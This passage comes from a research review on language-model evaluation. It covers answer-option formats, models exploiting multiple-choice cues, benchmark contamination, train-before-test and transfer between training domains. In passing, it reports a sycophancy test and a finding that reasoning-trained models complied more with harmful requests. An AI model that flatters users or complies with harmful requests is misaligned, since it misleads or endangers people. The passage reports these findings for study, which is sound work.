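Among current commercial models, scores can change a lot without changing the ranking. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six chatbots 150 questions about the news. They averaged 86.9% when given five answer options and 70% to 71% when given none, but ranked in the same order in both formats.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that rankings changed when models had to answer without seeing the options. They tested 17 models on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, using only questions that had a single correct answer and could be answered without the options. A second language model compared each free answer with the reference answer, and its judgements agreed with human graders' about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Accuracy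 on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points without options. Several openly available models dropped in the rankings, while some of OpenAI's smaller models rose. Chandak and colleagues suggested that companies optimise such models for conversation, where users seldom offer a list of answers.

The direction of the effect also depends on the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five leading models on matched questions with and without answer options. With options, scores were 9.2 points higher on MMLU, but 4.8 points lower on BBQ, a test of social bias, and 19.6 points lower on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so these differences combine the effects of question format and scoring method.

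Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven models answered six medical cases in two formats, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed. Without the options, ten went from fail to pass and six went from pass to fail. However, six of the ten improvements came from a single case about the spine, so gains and losses may not be as close in other cases. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared five commercial models on questions about long recordings. In 19% of the comparisons, a model was right only with options, and in 6% it was right only without them. On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given options.

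### How models use the options

The answer options themselves contain clues about which one is correct. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose answers without seeing the questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Other models do not necessarily use these clues when they can see the question.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much options help beyond random guessing. They gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks with and without options. If a model's accuracy is *M* with *k* options and *F* without them, then

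exploitation = *M* − (*F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*)

A model that scores 50% without seeing any answer options should score 62.5% when given four options, by guessing on the other half. If it scores 80%, its exploitation of the options is 17.5 points.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, generally exploited the options most. Just calculating a result and picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without them. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with a fixed program, which can reject a correct answer in unexpected wording, so some of the apparent benefit of options may come from grading. When models reasoned before they saw the options, multiple choice remained a good guide to their free-response performance.

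Models also differ in how well they can pick the right answer from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a test in which models saw the answer options for 400 Ukrainian legal questions but not the questions themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored about 18 points higher than Anthropic's Sonnet, while rewording the prompt changed each model's score by only 3 to 6 points. A stable difference like this could raise the correlations among multiple-choice tests, even those on unrelated subjects.

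In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) kept the options but made elimination harder by combining those from several questions into one list and asking models to match each question to its answer. On QuALITY, a reading test, accuracy fell by 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, and by 24 for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest. Eltahir and colleagues switched off reasoning where they could, which may explain why their result looks like the opposite of Raman and colleagues'. Without reasoning, strong models seem to recognise the right answer while weak ones rely on elimination. Reasoning lets strong models analyse the options as well.

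Across 11 models, rankings on the two versions of each text benchmark had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, with 0.96 for MMLU-Pro. The order changed mainly between models with similar scores. On QuALITY, for example, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points with separate options and trailed it by 2.1 with combined ones. Elimination alone therefore has a modest effect on rankings when models vary widely in strength. Because the combined lists still had lettered options, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of removing options altogether.

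### What a model's internal states reveal

A model may encode the right answer and still choose the wrong option. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) looked for such cases in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. As a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Park and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the correct option from the hidden state just before the model answered. When the probe was right and the model was wrong, they inferred that the model had encoded the answer without using it.

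| Test | Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy | Probe's accuracy minus Llama's, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, age bias | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, algorithmic tasks | 45.1% | +5.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, language tasks | 59.6% | +3.9 |
| MMLU, humanities | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU, STEM | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 74.0% | −0.6 |

The gap is small in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the two families that make up nearly all of Wu and colleagues' data. So unused knowledge of this kind probably doesn't explain much of their family effect, at least for models like these.

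The large gaps may not reflect unused knowledge either. Park and colleagues trained each probe on answered questions from the same dataset, so it could learn patterns specific to that dataset. About half of BBQ's questions have "undetermined" as the correct answer, and Llama chose that option too rarely. On TruthfulQA, the two models' probes scored 76% and 80%. Raman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a decision tree, a simple set of yes-or-no rules, scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without using the questions.

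A probe trained on one dataset usually didn't work on others, as it should have if the probes had found a general signal for truth. Some probes did transfer between tests of similar skills, such as from TruthfulQA to the age questions in BBQ. Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models use different internal directions for knowledge and for choice in different tasks.

They also adjusted the hidden states to make the models' choices follow the probes. This raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%, but if a probe has learned a shortcut, the adjustment passes it on to the model. Removing the answer options is a better check. Without them, the same method raised Qwen's TruthfulQA accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%, left BBQ almost unchanged, and lowered accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems from 91.6% to 90.7%. Some of the signal may carry over to free answers,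 but much less than the multiple-choice results suggest.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that a model's knowledge stays intact when the format is unfamiliar. It probes models' internal states on material increasingly unlike their training data. The probes perform poorly on such material, which the paper interprets as a sign that the knowledge itself is not robust.

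### Performance and competence

Wu and colleagues also suggested that tests understate models' peak ability by treating performance as competence. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what people know about their language, from performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer a test in the required format but may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

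*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes measuring a model's competence by the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance by its answers to prompts. This works well for grammar, where the probabilities of two sentences can be compared directly, but less well for a long calculation, because a model may find the right answer only after writing out the steps.

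Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding test methods lowered scores in analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judging grammar. Scores fell most for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Wu and colleagues' models range from GPT-2 to Gemma 3, so a demanding format could widen the differences between weak and strong models on every test that uses it.

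Comparisons between language models and people need similar care. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a grammar study in which people outperformed models after receiving context that the models did not get. A student who sits two history exams also usually gets instructions and knows how the examiner will mark the answers.

#### Hidden knowledge or poor generalisation?

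A multiple-choice test understates a model's knowledge if the model can give the right answer unaided but picks the wrong option. If it picks the right option but can't produce the answer unaided, the options may have supplied what it lacked. Scores on MMLU and similar tests are usually higher with options than without, so for current models the format is more likely to overstate unaided recall than to understate it.

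Tests that don't let a model write out its working are an important exception. Qwen2.5 7B scored 47.8% on GSM8K when Park and colleagues had it choose an option directly, and 91.6% when it answered freely. If Wu and colleagues' software scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, the models couldn't work through a calculation before answering, and their scores could understate the best they can do in subjects such as mathematics and physics.

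Liu and colleagues' training experiment supports both readings of a format failure. Mixed training raised the open score by four points on questions that were not in the training set. It is very unlikely to have taught the model those particular answers, so the model probably knew some of them already and learned to express them, or at least to phrase them in a way the judges accepted. This is evidence of hidden knowledge. But multiple-choice training brought no such gain. Practice in one format did not help in another, which is a failure to generalise in the ordinary sense.

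Knowledge that a model shows only when it can choose from a list of answers matters to a developer who wants to know what a little more training could achieve. It doesn't help a user who asks an open question and gets a wrong answer.

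## How much does shared training data explain?

Developers choose their own training data, so some models were trained on far more multiple-choice questions than others, and some were trained on the test questions themselves. Both differences can make scores within a benchmark family correlate.

### Two ways to prepare for a test

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions, such as MMLU's question about Bismarck's 1884 speech, or close variants of them. Training on the test task means training a model on material that resembles a test but doesn't contain its questions, such as thousands of other four-option questions about historical speeches. Training on the test task is similar to working through past papers, which can teach some history as well as exam technique.

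Wolfram suggested that contamination might affect a whole family at once, which is plausible for MMLU because its 57 subjects come in a single download. *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how public test sets spread to code repositories, forums and new datasets within months of release. Questions can also leak when developers train one model on another's output. The paper cites contamination rates from 2023, such as 45.4% for the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval.

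Deliberate preparation also tends to cover a whole family. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark? (2026)* models a developer who chooses which of a benchmark's datasets to train on, where each dataset takes a different amount of effort. In a family like MMLU, where every subject has the same format, adding another subject takes very little effort and raises the overall average that developers advertise.

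Preparing models for a benchmark family creates a family effect only when some models gain more from it than others. Suppose that scores on MMLU history, MMLU chemistry and a history test from another family all correlate with each other at 0.60, and each have a standard deviation of 8 points. Half the developers, regardless of how strong their models are, then add training material that raises every MMLU score by 8 points. The correlation within MMLU rises to 0.68, and the correlation between the two history tests falls to 0.54. If all the developers had added the material with the same effect, every correlation would have stayed at 0.60.

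Shared training data must be specific to a benchmark family to explain why correlations are higher within families than across them. A developer who prepares for MMLU may well prepare for BIG-Bench Hard too, which would raise correlations across the two families as well as within them.

### How common are near-duplicates?

Developers usually search their training data for exact copies of test questions, but reworded copies are much harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded copies in the training data that Ai2 has published for Olmo 3. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single list, and the training data contains a different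 program that does the same job.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used an embedding model to find the closest matches to each test question, then had a Google Gemini model judge a selection of them. A stronger Gemini model checked the matches the first one flagged.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, one of the tests in Wu and colleagues' score matrix. They also found duplicates for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, but none for MuSR. The data for one stage of post-training contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

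The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP one. In a hand-checked sample, the first Gemini model wrongly labelled up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. With 100 or more candidates per problem, even a small error rate could produce a false match for many problems, so the figure depends on how many false matches the second check removed. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far too many to be mainly errors. The CodeForces figure could also be too low, because the search did not cover 99% of the pretraining data.

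Standard filters, which look for long runs of identical words or characters, missed most of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

Some developers now check whether training data is similar in meaning to test questions, as well as whether the text matches. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test questions and tasks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is practical for a small set of training tasks but would take a great deal of computation for trillions of words of pretraining text.

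### What near-duplicates do to scores

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half. They then tested it on both halves and on another benchmark as a control.

| Benchmark and training | Half with copies in training | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
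| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, regenerated versions | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, no training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP, no training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on questions it had never trained on, just as much as on those it had. It did not improve on TrueDetective, a set of detective stories used as the control. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gains extend to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Training on text that merely resembled the MuSR questions made little difference.

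The researchers acknowledge that the controls are weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard for an improvement to show. The control for ZebraLogic was a science test, which is not closely related to logic puzzles. The training answers also included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the gain on MuSR may therefore come from imitating a stronger model's method, and a better teacher did lead to larger gains.

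MBPP had the most suitable control, HumanEval, which also asks for short Python programs. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, while training on exact copies didn't help. The standard errors are nearly four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it is evidence that training on semantic duplicates of one benchmark can improve scores on another.

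A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about four in every 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of any given test question. They applied that rate to half of MuSR, replacing 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with duplicates. After ten passes through the data, versions of Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half of MuSR than they did after training without the duplicates.

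For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the clean model getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The share of duplicates may also be high for MuSR, since the search had found no natural duplicates of it. Even so, the experiment shows that a fairly small share of the fine-tuning data can raise scores on questions it does not contain.

If such duplicates are more common in some developers' data than in others', they could produce strong correlations among tests that share a format and a style of question. But the experiment did not involve a family with varied subjects, so it doesn't show whether duplicates of MMLU's history questions would raise a model's chemistry score. The simpler explanation for a correlation between those two scores is that the same training data contains duplicates from both subjects.

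### Choosing data to suit a benchmark

Developers can also raise scores without using any test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks (2025)* describes an experiment with more than 500 models by researchers at Apple. They ranked web documents by their similarity to the training examples that come with ten benchmarks, including MMLU. They then pretrained models on the top-ranked documents, after removing any that overlapped with the test questions.

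This improved results on nine of the ten benchmarks compared with a strong general method of choosing data, and it reached the same average accuracy with about half the computing power. The documents were not close copies of the examples, since even the best matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. But the removal step looked for shared runs of words, so it could have missed semantic duplicates.

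These gains came with weaker performance on a broader range of tasks. When the researchers instead chose documents to resemble 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat the general method on the original ten. Preparing models for one set of tests can therefore help them on others, especially if the first set is varied.

Most developers do something similar less directly. They try a way of selecting data, train a model, look at its benchmark scores and revise the selection. This way, a developer can end up with data that suits a benchmark without ever training on its questions.

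In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proposed giving every model the same relevant training before testing it. Wang and Heckel (2026) report in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that this removed apparent performance differences between older and newer models. The newer models had scored higher partly because their training had prepared them better for the tests.

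### Train-before-test

Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to the disagreement between benchmarks. Their 61 models came from six families and ranged from a 70-million-parameter Pythia to 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. They chose 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each, covering language, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

First they tested every model as it was. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions. They tried three learning rates, trained for five passes through the data, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, each of which they tested on new questions from its own benchmark.

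| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Kendall's tau, all 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Language understanding (9 benchmarks) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common sense (4) | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Question answering (5) | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Science (2) | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics (2) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medicine (2) | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Variance explained by first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
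| Variance explained by first component, Qwen models | 74% | 93% |

As tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%, so the share they rank differently fell by half. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Both exceptions involved Social IQA, which in one case was paired with another commonsense test.

The mathematics figure comes from one pair of benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K. MathQA is multiple choice, while GSM8K requires a written answer, so the difference in format may explain some of the initial disagreement. The largest improvement was for Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions without answer options. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

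Subject mattered little after fine-tuning. Weighting the published averages by the number of pairs gives a mean tau before fine-tuning of 0.57 within subject categories and 0.50 across them. After fine-tuning, the means are 0.77 within categories and 0.75 across them.

### Why unequal preparation could explain the disagreement

Suppose that after thorough practice, model A would score 70% on a history test and model B would score 65%. Before this practice, B scores 64% because its developer has already trained it on similar questions, while A scores 55%. A scores higher than B on a chemistry test that neither developer has prepared for, so the two tests rank the models in opposite orders. If both models then get the same thorough practice for each test, A gains 15 points in history, B gains one, and A comes first on both tests.

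If unequal preparation were common, giving models the same fine-tuning should make their rankings agree more, and it did. To check whether fine-tuning had merely created a new ranking, Zhang and colleagues also measured the models' perplexity on text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For models with pretraining only, perplexity rankings before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore revealed a ranking that was already present in how well these models predicted ordinary text.

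Short tests are not the main reason for the initial disagreement either. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, mean tau rose from 0.51 to 0.80.

But fine-tuning also teaches every model what kind of answer the test requires, besides cancelling out differences in preparation. Five solved examples can hardly teach a model much about a subject, yet putting them in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, raised mean tau from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the total improvement.

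The developer of the eight Pythia models trained them all on the same text, so unequal preparation can't explain any disagreement among them. Yet their mean tau was only 0.25 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.88 afterwards. A likely reason is that small models score close to chance on many tests until they learn the task, and luck largely determines the order of scores near chance. This effect probably also contributed to the improvement across all 61 models. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve after fine-tuning, so their results cover tests where the method works reasonably well.

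Some models may also learn faster than others. *No Second Run (2026)* reports that a model with a lower initial score can overtake a higher-scoring one after the same fine-tuning, and attributes this to greater "learning aptitude". If that explanation is right, the initial scores could have been a fair measure of what both models knew, with no difference in preparation to correct for.

The halving therefore suggests that unequal preparation explains at most half of the disagreement in these data, and possibly less. It also only partly answers Wu and colleagues, because unequal practice would not make rankings disagree if practice for one test helped equally with every other. Train-before-test suggests that the models' underlying strengths are fairly general, but that much of what they gain from preparing for a particular test helps little with others.

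#### Reinforcement learning instead of a training set

The choice of training questions can affect the result of train-before-test. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the same mathematics model on each of four sets of reasoning examples, its score on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, varied by more than 16 points. Some benchmarks also lack suitable training questions. MMLU's official training set consists largely of reading comprehension, which prepares models poorly for its exam questions.

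Wang and Heckel used reinforcement learning instead, which rewards a model for good answers. They first trained each model on one question with a known answer. Then they trained it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding each answer that matched the model's most common answer over 32 attempts. This raised the correlation between GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. Zhang and colleagues found a similar improvement for the same two tests.

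To check whether training on test questions without their answers causes contamination, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and compared their scores on the two halves. The scores were almost the same.

They also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. After every model received the same reinforcement learning, the difference almost disappeared, although versions trained on the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel concluded that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task.

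The clearest example is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, whose score on MATH500 rose from 0.6% to 40.5% after training on one solved problem. It could not have learned that much mathematics from one problem, so it must already have had most of the ability. Smaller gains are harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning may teach the original model some reasoning habits that the fine-tuned versions had already learned. Equal scores afterwards therefore don't prove that the models were equally good before.

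### Does equal preparation remove the family gap?

Zhang and colleagues sorted their benchmarks by subject and did not test for a family effect. But seven of the 24 belong to GLUE, a collection of language tests from 2018, and the paper gives the correlation for every pair. Two others, ANLI and WiC, have similar tasks but are not part of GLUE. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, as do two of the GLUE tests. Averaging the published correlations gives a rough comparison.

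| Pairs of benchmarks | Mean tau before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two GLUE tests | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| A GLUE test and ANLI or WiC | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| A GLUE test and one of the other 15 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

Before fine-tuning, GLUE tests agreed more with each other than with most outside tests, but they agreed almost as well with ANLI and WiC, which are outside GLUE. The similarity of the tasks therefore seems to have mattered more than membership of GLUE. After fine-tuning, the GLUE tests agreed no better with each other than with tests of science, mathematics or medicine.

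We would expect this result if unequal preparation for a type of task had produced the gap, but it comes from a single, narrow family. The 24 benchmarks did not include MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard, so nobody yet knows whether the same treatment would remove the gap that Wu and colleagues found between those two.

### What a ranking of potential leaves out

Zhang and colleagues describe the scores after fine-tuning as a measure of a model's potential, as opposed to its performance without further training. The rankings of potential agree so well partly because the models differ so much in size. Among models of similar size, agreement was much lower:

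| Parameters | Mean tau before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The first component also rises with pretraining compute. Fine-tuning therefore makes it easier to see that larger models with more pretraining are better at nearly everything, but it is a less reliable way to choose between two models of the same size.

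All 61 models date from before 2025, and none has more than 14 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far stronger, and developers have prepared them for many more kinds of task. They may be more equally prepared than the older models, because every large developer now trains for the same well-known benchmarks, or less equally, because post-training has become so extensive. Outside researchers can't easily find out which is true, because many commercial developers don't allow the necessary fine-tuning.

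Most of the 24 benchmarks are also multiple choice. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs (2026)* reports that a pretrained model's accuracy on tests like MMLU correlates only weakly with its performance on open-ended tasks after post-training. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because those MMLU scores came from models that had not been fine-tuned for the test. But it is a reason not to assume that their rankings extend to writing or conversation.

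Finally, a consistent ranking of models by potential is not evidence that training on one benchmark improves performance on another. Zhang and colleagues tested each fine-tuned copy of a model only on the benchmark whose training questions were used to tune it. They never tested a MathQA copy on GSM8K, so the tau of 0.84 between the two benchmarks compares rankings of models trained separately for each test.

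## Does training on one set of questions improve answers to related ones?

Other researchers have run many training experiments, mostly on small open models, of the kind Wolfram considered too laborious. Training a model in one skill often raises its scores in others, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from the skill itself.

### The basic experiment

Researchers train a copy of a model on some of the questions in a set, A, and test it before and after training. The tests include questions from A that were not used in training and questions from other sets that resemble A less and less.

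Training can raise scores for reasons that have nothing to do with the content of A. The model may learn to finish its answers, or to put them where the scoring program looks for them. A good experiment therefore trains another copy for just as long on unrelated material:

transfer from A to B = change on B after training on A − change on B after control training

If training on history questions raises a model's chemistry score by six points, and training on unrelated questions in the same format raises it by four, only two of the six points come from the history content.

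The control can make a large difference. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained each copy on 5,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, science, logic (working out which characters in a story are lying) or mixed puzzles. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

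| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training raised the mathematics score by at least 18 points, and training on mathematics problems gave a score less than five points above the average for the other three kinds. On the logic test, training on logic problems gave a score 68 points above the other three. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already included a lot of mathematics, and that reinforcement learning in almost any domain helps the model use what it learned.

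GPQA's science questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, probably because many of its answers were not in a form the scorer could read, and it scored 19.6% after mathematics training. Since both scores are worse than guessing, the nine-point gain is not evidence that mathematics helped with science. The science training used only multiple-choice questions, so it taught the test's format along with the subject.

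*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar problem. A small Qwen model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements improved from 13% to 65% on MATH500. But 42 of those 52 points came during an initial stage in which the model imitated worked examples, and the paper attributes part of the jump to learning the answer template.

Even training on ordinary conversation can raise mathematics scores. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. Training on mathematics problems did not improve open-ended tasks as much as training on chat prompts did, because gains on those tasks depended on a model scoring the answers and grew as the training prompts became more open-ended.

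### Does mathematical training help elsewhere?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Many were good at mathematics but had not improved at other tasks, or had even got worse at them. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept their other skills better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce answers written by someone else.

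These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with each method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right.

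| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
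| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score on every other test. Supervised fine-tuning helped with science and planning but lowered the other six scores.

Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's choice of words far more than reinforcement learning did. When they asked for a resignation email, supervised fine-tuning shifted the ranking of 158 tokens in the reply, including many like "Wait" and "Alternatively", while reinforcement learning shifted only 14. A model that has learned to deliberate over everything may do badly on short, simple tasks.

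Some of the scores are poor measures of ability. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so the scorer must have rejected most of the answers to produce a score of 2.3%. The planning score started so low that much of its rise may also come from the model learning to answer in the expected format. The average for the other three reasoning tests rises from 36.6% to 46.2% after reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5% after supervised fine-tuning.

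Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

transferability index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain in mathematics

Relative gains give much more weight to tests with low starting scores. The rise in planning from 10.7% to 65.4% counts as a gain of 511%, and the rise in programming from 29.7% to 40.6% as a gain of 37%. The index also becomes very large when a model improves little in mathematics. A version trained on shorter solutions raised its mathematics average by only about five points and received the highest index, 741.5.

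Some of the published figures also seem to be wrong. Applying the formula to the scores above gives an index of about 86 for supervised fine-tuning and 84 for reinforcement learning on the four other reasoning tests, but the paper reports 68.6 and 79.6. The average score on those tests after reinforcement learning should be 51.0%, not 60.0%. The individual scores are therefore a better guide than the index, and on most tests they are still higher for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning.

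### Is reinforcement learning better for transfer?

Huan and colleagues' results fit Chu and colleagues' earlier slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning). Later experiments suggest that the contrast depends largely on how researchers do the fine-tuning.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, used the same base model and a similar method. After training it for one pass through 20,480 mathematics solutions, they too found weak transfer. When they continued for eight passes, scores in programming, science and instruction following fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting points.

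| Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with full reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same problems, final summaries only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Arithmetic game with full reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

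The version trained on final summaries is a control for answer format, because the summaries show how to present an answer but omit the long reasoning before it. Training on them raised the science score by 4 points, compared with 19 for the full reasoning, so learning the answer format cannot explain most of the gain. Training on the arithmetic game also improved performance in science and programming, although the game contains neither. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general habits from the reasoning, such as checking its work and abandoning a failed approach.

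The same training helped a weaker model much less. Qwen3-8B-Base gained two points in programming, compared with almost 18 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Models trained on full reasoning also became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

The two studies also report different scores for the same model before further training. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 60.4% on MATH500 in Huan and colleagues' study and 77.8% in Ren and colleagues' study. On HaluEval, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 2.3% in the first study and raised it from 54.7% to 72.8% in the second. Differences in prompts and scoring can evidently affect results as much as the transfer that researchers are trying to measure.

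#### Giving both methods the same amount of data

In reinforcement learning, a model usually makes several attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning often uses one solution per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* whether this difference could explain the results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning did less well with about 15,000 solutions, but it caught up with about 138,000, as many as reinforcement learning had used. About 98,000 of those solutions had wrong final answers but may still have contained useful steps.

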